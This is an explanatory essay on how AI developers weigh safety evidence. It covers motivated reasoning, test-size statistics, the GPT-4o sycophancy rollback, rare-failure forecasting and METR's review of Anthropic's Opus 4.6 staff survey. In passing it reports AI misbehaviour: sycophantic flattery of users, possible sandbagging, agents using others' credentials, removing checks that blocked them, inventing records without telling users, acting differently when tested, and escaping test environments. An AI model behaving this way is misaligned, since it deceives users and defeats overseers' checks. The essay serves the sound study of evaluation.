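Some common reasons for confidence would be just as strong if the model were flawed, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. The most obvious is wanting to ship. If a team has promised customers the coding agent by the end of the month, it has a reason to hope that the agent is safe, and staff may also have money at stake, but neither affects how often the agent will delete files.

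Effort already spent on a safeguard can persuade staff that it works. If engineers have worked on a filter for six months, their colleagues may feel that doubting it would be insulting. Before anyone has tested the filter, the effort is weak evidence that it works, since careful work succeeds more often than careless work. Once red-teamers have got through the filter, the six months of work should not make anyone judge that result more leniently.

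Colleagues' confidence can be good evidence, but it is easy to count the same evidence twice. If five evaluators say a model is safe after each examining different transcripts, their agreement is strong evidence. But if four of them formed their view by reading the fifth's summary, the company has only one independent opinion, and an error in the summary would have produced the same agreement. It helps to ask each person what they looked at before asking what they concluded.

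Habit is the hardest of these reasons to notice because nobody has to argue for it. A team that has approved the last six models may treat approval as the normal outcome of a review and look only for reasons to depart from it. The earlier approvals are some evidence that the new model is safe if it resembles the previous models and the team would have heard about any harm those models caused, but they are much weaker evidence if the new model has abilities the others lacked.

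### Reasoning towards a wanted answer

A launch date can bias how evaluators weigh the evidence about a model's safety, though few would defend the date itself as a reason for thinking the model safe. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) reviewed the experiments and set out the standard account.

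Kunda argued that people who want to believe something can do so only if they can build a case that they think would convince a neutral observer. But their wish for a particular answer affects which memories they search and which rules of inference they use. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to other memories and rules.

One experiment she described used an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, or among women when the article presented the danger as minor.

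Kunda argues that motivated reasoning is limited by people's ability to build a respectable case for the conclusion they want. An evaluator who has watched a model wipe a server will struggle to build such a case that it is harmless. Motivated reasoning has far more room when the tests are saturated and the company has to make a holistic judgement, because an honest person could then make a reasonable case either that the model is safe or that it isn't.

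In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez proposed that people scrutinise unwelcome information more than welcome information, and so need less information to reach a conclusion they welcome. In one of their three experiments, participants had to decide which of two students was more intelligent, and expected to work closely with the one they chose. When one student was unpleasant, participants needed less information to decide that he was less intelligent than the other student than to decide that he was more intelligent.

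In the other two experiments, participants tested their saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and told others it meant they had the deficiency. Those told they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result as final and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated it as less accurate.

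Part of this has an innocent explanation. People who feel well have some reason to doubt a paper test strip that indicates they are ill, and it is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. An evaluator with good grounds for thinking a model safe may likewise start by looking for a bug when a test comes out badly. But checking only the bad results will lower the count of failures even if every correction is right.

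Suppose the coding agent's evaluators had agreed that five destructive actions in 10,000 tasks would refute the claim, and the automatic counter finds six. They read those six logs and find that a broken tool, not the agent, caused two of the destructive actions. Four remain, so the claim survives. But nobody has read the other 9,994 logs to see whether the counter missed any, and two missed ones would bring the total back to six.

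### Checks a judge can use

Judges can ask whether they would have questioned a result if it had gone the other way. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this approach by giving people with strong views on capital punishment two studies with opposing results. Participants tended to find fault with the study they disagreed with, and telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

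In practice, a developer should inspect good and bad results in the same way. If the coding agent's evaluators read every log with a failure, they should also read a random sample of the logs without one. Anthropic did something similar when it checked whether Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of dangerous capabilities. *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the procedure, in which Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, had another Claude model grade them for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and had a researcher review the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging, but warned that a subtle kind could easily escape such a check.

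A pass should raise the judges' confidence that a model is safe only if a failure would have lowered it. The earlier example shows why. With the weaker test, evaluators should expect a pass 93.5% of the time, which would leave an 8.6% chance of a flaw, and a failure 6.5% of the time, which would leave a 31% chance. The average of those two chances, weighted by how often each result is expected, is the 10% they started with. If they would explain away any failure and stay at 10%, a pass cannot justify an estimate below 10%.

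This check is hardest to satisfy when a company has never specified what a bad result would look like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's latest tests for biological risk. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement was enough to make the model dangerous, but he wants to know what number would have triggered the threshold. Without a specified number, a company could keep judging its models to be below the threshold even as each one is a little more capable than the last.

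A third question is whether the judge would say the same if no release depended on it. Judges can't reliably answer this by introspection, because people who reason towards a conclusion they want still feel objective. The company can get a better answer by removing the model's name from the results and giving them to an evaluator who has no part in the launch. Or it can ask its own judges, before they give their verdict, what they would conclude if a rival's model had produced the same results. The judges may be unfair to the rival, but if the two verdicts differ, at least one rests on something other than the evidence.

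### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company counts the wrong things as evidence. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) candidly describes how the company came to approve the update.

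Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Internal experts had also spent time talking to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

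The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective remarks. It launched the update, mainly because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The likelihood ratio helps to explain the mistake. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, so a sycophantic model was about as likely to score well as a sound one. The A/B test was a worse guide, because people often enjoy agreement, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Users were therefore at least as likely to approve of a sycophantic model as of a sound one, and their approval may even have been a warning of this flaw. Of these signals, only the testers' unease clearly pointed towards sycophancy.

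The A/B test was also partly circular. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI had in effect trained the model to please users and then treated their approval as evidence that the training had gone well. OpenAI thinks that the added reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

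The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also said it would block a launch because of qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before release. The promise about qualitative signals matters most, because a sycophancy test will not catch other flaws that nobody has thought to measure.

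### When an expert's unease is evidence

This case is memorable because the testers were right, and OpenAI does not say how often testers felt that something was off before launches that went well. The case alone therefore doesn't show that a company should always listen to uneasy testers. Suppose testers report unease about 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. A report of unease then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 10% probability of a flaw to 25%, which is easily enough to justify a delay while staff investigate. If the same testers report unease about 60% of sound models too, their reports don't change the probability of a flaw.

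An expert's feeling about a model can count as evidence even if the expert can't explain it. Someone who has talked to many versions of a model may notice a change before they can describe it, although long daily use can also make them less likely to notice. It matters more that the expert forms the view independently. A tester who becomes uneasy after hearing that a respected colleague is worried adds little new evidence. If good scores then make a tester stop feeling uneasy, the only useful signal may be lost. The scores for GPT-4o would have encouraged testers to dismiss their unease in this way.

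Staff can often test a tester's vague feeling that something is wrong. They can ask for the conversations that felt wrong, write twenty more like them, and compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which model gave which. If OpenAI had done this with GPT-4o, the comparison would probably have revealed the flattery, since the flattery became clear so quickly after launch. If the comparison shows no difference, staff should give the feeling less weight but need not dismiss it, because the twenty conversations may have missed what the tester noticed.

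A developer can learn how much weight to give testers' unease by having each tester write down a view of the model before seeing any scores, then comparing those notes with what happened after release. After enough launches, the company could replace the invented 60% and 20% with its own estimates.

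## How much confidence test results can support

A developer launches too few models to learn quickly how reliable its testers' unease is, but it can run thousands of test tasks before a single launch. If the model passes every task, simple arithmetic shows how much that result can establish, which is usually less than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose the coding agent completes n test tasks without a destructive action. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent of one another, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, staff can set this probability to 5%:

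(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The claim was that the coding agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. A team that runs 3,000 tasks without a failure can bound the failure rate only at 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit. To support the claim, the team needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and more if the agent fails at all.

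| Failures seen | 95% upper bound after n tasks | Tasks needed to support "fewer than 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 105,000 |

The 3,000 clean tasks are still evidence. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks would complete them all without failing about 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 would do so 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the worse agent to the better one is therefore 0.23, which should noticeably lower the judges' probability that they have the worse agent but falls well short of establishing the claim.

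The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the claim is true. If the agent's real failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would find no failures. To get a probability for the claim, the judges also need an estimate from before the test. The probability would also be about 95% if they had thought every failure rate equally likely, but lower if they had good reason to suspect the agent.

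### Claims too strong to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered flight software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support the claim that software meets this limit. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

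Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular way around the problem, which is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This relies on the versions failing independently, so that they almost never fail together. In experiments, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict, and showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as before. The same difficulty arises when a developer adds a monitor to a model. If the agent attempts a destructive action in 1 in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those attempts, there will be a missed attempt in 1 in 100,000 tasks. If the monitor instead misses half of the attempts, because the agent's mistakes tend to be ones that are also hard for the monitor to detect, there will be one in 1 in 2,000 tasks.

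Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing, if the people judging it have no other grounds for confidence. If employees set the coding agent 50,000 tasks a week, it gets 30,000 in three working days. By this result, even after 30,000 test tasks without a destructive action, the chance of a first one within three working days is about 50%.

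This doesn't contradict the claim, which would allow about 65 such actions in three months. But it shows that the claim would offer little reassurance if a single failure were a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a practical amount of testing can leave judges confident of an extremely low failure rate only if they were nearly confident before it. Most of their confidence therefore has to come from something other than the tests, such as an understanding of why the system can't fail in the way they fear.

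AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. If each coding task takes ten minutes, 100 copies can do 30,000 tasks in about two days, so testing can support claims about moderately rare failures. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million would require 30 million tasks without a failure. That would take the same 100 copies nearly six years, and the developer would have replaced the model by then.

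### When the rule does not hold

The 3/n bound also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones, the runs are independent, and staff count every run and notice every failure. All these assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings tested. The problem is worse for agents than for chatbots, since an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its permissions and sometimes other agents. Even a good random sample includes few examples of unusual tasks. If 1% of employees' tasks involve clearing out old files, 30,000 test tasks will include about 300 of them. If the model fails none of those, evaluators can set an upper bound on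 its failure rate for such tasks, but no tighter than 1 in 100. If the test set contains no such tasks, the result gives no direct information about them.

Using records of real work makes the sample more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from real use, removing identifying details and having different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the software tools' responses, but inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. Monitoring employees' use avoids the simulation, though OpenAI points out that its researchers work differently from other users, so the findings may not apply to them.

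If a model recognises when it is being tested, a series of tests without failures may only limit its likely failure rate in tests. Its failure rate in real use can be higher or lower. OpenAI was surprised to find that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately measure failure rates in real use.

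Repeated runs may also not be independent. Suppose staff reach 30,000 runs by having the agent attempt 300 tasks 100 times each. If the agent always handles a given task in the same way, they have only 300 independent observations. More likely, outcomes on the same task are partly correlated. Statisticians then divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same task. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Staff can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because all the outcomes are the same, so writing more tasks is safer than repeating the old ones.

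Rerunning a test until the model passes weakens the result, even if nobody means to cheat. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. If its developers repeat the whole test after each failure, perhaps because they have changed the prompt in a way that makes no real difference, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 23%. Extending a test has a similar effect. A team might plan to stop at 30,000 tasks if there are no failures, but to go on to 47,000 if it sees one. An agent at the limit would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing, so the team could claim only about 92% confidence. To allow the second chance and still claim 95%, the team has to choose larger numbers at the start.

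Finally, an evaluator or a grading model may miss failures. If the grader notices a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). A grader that catches half the destructive actions doubles the bound, to 1 in 5,000 after 30,000 tasks with no failures noticed. Staff can estimate d by planting failures in the logs, but even if the grader finds all of 20 planted failures, it could still miss up to 14% of failures like them.

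### Forecasting failures before they appear

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so every question has some probability of producing a dangerous behaviour, and evaluators can measure that probability even if the first answer is harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures across far more queries than they test.

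Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that if they plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score against the score, the points for the highest scores should lie roughly on a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, which lets them use 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 will be.

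The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring to developers, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores.

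The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Some of those errors probably concern probabilities too small to matter. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast that relies on ten scores is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

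The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and these experiments considered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. Most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write. A coding agent, by contrast, has to carry out each attempt in full. Giving it 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, more than three times the number the rule of three requires. The extra runs may still be worthwhile, because staff can use them to find out which tasks are dangerous and fix them before anything goes wrong.

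Developers can also search for rare failures directly. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to change tasks and settings, watch how a model responds and try again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible and help staff test whether the safeguards would catch it, but it can't establish how often the failure would happen in ordinary work, because the auditors choose their cases to provoke it.

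### Anthropic's advice on building tests

Anthropic addressed many of these weaknesses in recommendations it published on 13 November 2026. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety test as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and distinguishes this from a test of particular capabilities. The company also admits there that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests someone built.

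Ryan reports three priorities for developers: define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Noise can be large even in a test with 1,000 questions. If one model answers 95% of them acceptably and its successor answers 96% acceptably, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 percentage points when the two sets of answers are independent, so the successor may be no safer.

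The advice on graders matters because developers increasingly use language models to mark other models' answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these graders can overlook harmful information and favour long answers or answers from their own company's models. A grader might pass an answer that contains dangerous instructions because it also includes a warning. In an August 2026 test of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, Anthropic found that a model's judgments matched those of experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging research is harder than noticing that an agent deleted a file, so the result is weak evidence about simple graders, but it is a reason to check graders on the task they will do.

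Anthropic also wants developers to test whole conversations, since people often extract harmful information gradually, through questions that may each look harmless alone. In one of its examples, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. Testing this way can raise the failure rate a great deal, even if the conversation doesn't escalate. A model that responds inappropriately in 1% of its replies would fail about 18% of conversations with twenty replies.

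Business Standard reports that Anthropic wants developers to involve subject experts such as psychologists and biologists, measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and use new and varied questions in case the model saw the old ones in training. Anthropic also distinguishes observational tests, which measure how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a particular change altered that behaviour.

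The recommendation to limit models' internet access makes tests safer but may make them less realistic. Ryan reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need it. These precautions are sensible because models have broken out of test environments. But a model that will have internet access when deployed may behave differently without it, so the developer needs other evidence of how the model behaves with access.

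Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects users, suggests at least 100 different items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. By the rule of three, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at about 3 in 100 if it has 100 items, and about 3 in 1,000 if it has 1,000. Tests of these sizes are suitable for measuring common failures and comparing models. They are far too small to support the claim about the coding agent, and no developer should cite one with no failures as evidence that a catastrophic failure is extremely rare.

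The number of runs a test needs also depends on the kind of claim. In guidance on outside testing, OpenAI says that most tests examine what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds or how models compare. It says a report should specify which claim the test was designed to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. A single genuine success can show that a model has a capability, but a claim that failures are rare may need tens of thousands of runs.

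### How doubts add up

Even a perfect test supports only one step in an argument that a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues examined how doubts about separate steps combine, using a small part of a safety case arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot help attackers much. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component.

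They calculated this with two methods from Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. The product method assumes the components are independent and multiplies the confidence in each. Since 0.993^7 is about 0.95, each of the seven components needs 99.3% confidence for the overall confidence to be about 95%. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each component. If each doubt is 0.7%, the total doubt is at most 4.9%, so the overall confidence is at least about 95%.

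The methods differ more when the doubts are larger. With seven components at 95% each, the product method gives 0.95^7, or about 70%. Adding the doubts gives 7 × 5% = 35%, which leaves 65%. The 65% figure is a guaranteed minimum, because the probability that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of their individual failure probabilities, however the components are related. If the same hidden error would make all seven fail together, the overall confidence could be as high as 95%.

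The seven assumptions behind the coding agent's clean test can serve as an example. The percentages are invented.

| Step in the argument | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks resemble employees' real tasks | 90% | 10% |
| The runs are independent enough | 95% | 5% |
| Staff counted every run | 99% | 1% |
| The grader catches destructive actions | 95% | 5% |
| The agent behaves in tests as it does at work | 85% | 15% |
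| Employees use the version that staff tested | 99% | 1% |
| The clean result was not luck | 95% | 5% |

The product method gives about 64% and the sum of doubts gives 58%. Running more tests barely helps. Staff could raise the last figure from 95% to 99.9% with about 69,000 clean tasks, but that would raise the product only to 68%. Halving the doubt about whether the agent behaves the same way at work would raise the product to 70%.

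An overall confidence of 64% means there is a 36% chance that the argument fails somewhere, not a 36% chance that the agent is unsafe, because the agent may meet its limit even if the argument fails. Staff can also add a separate argument for the same claim, such as one based on the permissions that limit what the agent can delete. If two arguments were independent and each had a 90% chance of being sound, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was sound. Barrett and colleagues note that their result depends on every component being necessary, and that several diverse arguments for one claim might improve it. But two arguments that rely on the same logs are not independent, just as Butler and Finelli's separately written programs were not.

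### Whether confidence should be a number

Some safety engineers think nobody should base decisions on such calculations. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed a dozen techniques. Proponents had usually supported them with an example that produced a plausible answer, and had seldom tested them in experiments or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also produce implausible answers, and concluded that they needed much more validation before being used to decide whether a critical system was safe to operate.

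A formula for combining confidence levels can mislead. Suppose staff are 99% confident in each of six steps of an argument and 10% confident in the seventh. Averaging these figures gives 86%, although the argument almost certainly fails. Multiplying them gives about 9%, which is more sensible. But the result still depends on how staff divide the argument into steps and whether they have left one out, because doubt about a missing step isn't counted.

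The percentages are a bigger problem. Few people can tell whether they are 95% or 99.3% sure of something, yet over seven steps that difference changes confidence in the conclusion from 70% to 95%. The rule of three applies to the judges too. To show that they are wrong about at most 0.7% of the steps they rate at 99.3%, they would need a record of about 430 such steps without a mistake. No developer is likely to have such a record for judgements about catastrophic risk.

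Barrett and colleagues accept much of this. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, and doubt that developers could reach 99.3% confidence in steps that depend on predicting the future. They still recommend trying, because evaluators who must put a number on each step have to say which steps they doubt, and this can improve a safety case. They propose ranking those doubts by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

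The reply is a convincing defence of using numbers inside the team. In the coding example, staff can see that the agent's behaviour at work deserves attention before another round of tests, even if they don't believe the 64%. The reply is much less convincing as a reason to release a model once the total passes some figure, because staff who want to reach 95% can raise a few estimates slightly, and nobody could show that the new estimates were wrong.

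Staff can avoid most of these objections by using the numbers only to set an upper limit on their confidence. An argument that needs all its steps can't be more certain than its weakest step, whatever formula staff use and however the steps are related. If evaluators are only 85% confident that the agent behaves the same way in real use as in tests, they can't be more than 85% confident in the argument, even after a million clean tests. Giving every step a figure also makes it harder for a developer to leave the weakest one out of the discussion.

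## Asking staff for their judgement

When no test can settle a step in a safety argument, a developer may have to rely mostly on what its own staff believe. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. This is the best-documented case of a developer basing a safety judgement on staff opinion, because Anthropic published the answers and METR later reviewed the questions.

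### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

The tests had almost stopped being useful. A score below 0.6 on one set of small research projects would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. In another test, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code. It sped the code up 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold improvement represents about 40 hours of expert work, and took the result as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance.

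Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had gone mainly to the heaviest users of its models. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But, as Anthropic acknowledged, people who have hardly used a model can't know much about what it can do.

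Eleven employees answered that this was unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then contacted those five, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card reported the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, repeated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

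The employees' comments were more informative than the count. Some said that, with guidance, the model could finish a week of an entry-level researcher's work in less than a day. But employees also said it lacked taste, missed the consequences of changes that no test covered, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Nobody thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous one. Employees estimated that the model raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

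Anthropic openly called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold. But the risk report included the tally of zero without the five original answers.

### METR's objections

On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of this part of the risk report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. One version judges the report as first issued, and the other allows for corrections that METR expected. The second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examines the survey in detail and grades each problem as minor, significant or critical. METR found no critical problems, but it thought the survey could not show that dangerous capabilities were very unlikely.

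The most damaging objection is that the lowest answer covered too wide a range. It was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance had to tick the same box as one who saw a 49% chance. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 30%, Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He argues that a developer should treat a model as having reached the threshold if there is a 10% chance that it has, because the developer has to rule the threshold out, not merely find it unlikely. Anthropic had applied this standard to the weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

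Mowshowitz also asks how many employees would have had to say yes to change the decision. Anthropic had not set a number. It expected a model at the threshold to receive many affirmative answers across most or all of its research areas, so several employees could say yes without producing a clear result.

Some of the survey's wording favoured ruling out the next safety level. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told employees at the start that their answers were a main input on ruling that level out or in. The label on the table containing the crucial question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR does not object to telling people what a survey is for, but thinks the framing might have nudged employees towards understating the model's capabilities. It graded this concern as minor, and the effect can't have been overwhelming, since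 five people still gave the unwelcome answer.

METR also graded the follow-up as minor. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, but the summaries METR received gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Mowshowitz is more suspicious and wonders whether the conversations amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes.

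Anthropic contacted only the five employees with worrying answers, which would have biased the count even if the conversations were neutral. Any of the other eleven who had misread the question in the opposite direction had no chance to correct the mistake, so the number of yeses could only fall. If all five misunderstood the question or changed their minds after a short discussion, the question was probably unclear, which is a reason to doubt the other eleven answers too.

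One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In its review of the original report, METR considered this a significant problem. It wrote that a more accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to make that clear in a revised report and to add the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to scaffolding, but the report left the word out, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

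The small sample matters less than it might seem, because a larger one would not correct a mistake that all the staff make. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a view, up to about 17% of their colleagues might still hold it, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Surveying 160 people would only measure more exactly what share of the staff thinks the model could replace a researcher. METR recommended a larger sample but graded this problem, too, as minor.

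Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. METR argues that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. This would still be possible if staff clearly answered that the model could not replace a researcher. Anthropic had also used the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thinks it probably would be, but wants to see the argument.

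### Developers' estimates of their own speed

METR doubted that the employees' estimates were calibrated, meaning that events they called 10% likely would happen about 10% of the time. It especially doubted that they could judge how much more a model they had not used for long could do with better tools. Its doubts came from its own trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

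The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to reduce the time they needed by 24%. The tools increased it by 19%, but after finishing, the programmers still believed the tools had reduced it by 20%.

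METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and no longer found the slowdown, as it reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

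The error in the programmers' estimates is still relevant, because better tools do not by themselves make people better at noticing how much the tools help. The programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees had the same tendency, Opus 4.6 was less useful than they reported and the conclusion was safer than the survey suggested. This inference is unreliable, because judging one's own speed on a task is different from judging whether a model could replace a colleague, and the survey's wording encouraged the opposite error. The trial is therefore a good reason to want measurements alongside opinions, but it does not show whether the 16 employees were more likely to overestimate or underestimate the model.

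### How METR could agree with the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but objected that the risk report did not establish this. If the report had been its only evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

This is consistent, because METR had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by the time of the review the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how employees used the model, results from an index of capabilities and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful, but not enough without evidence from outside the company.

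METR's review suggests that Anthropic's judgement was right. Whether Anthropic's leaders had good grounds for confidence when they made it, however, depends on what they could know in February. Months of uneventful public use were good evidence by May, but Anthropic had to decide before there had been any.

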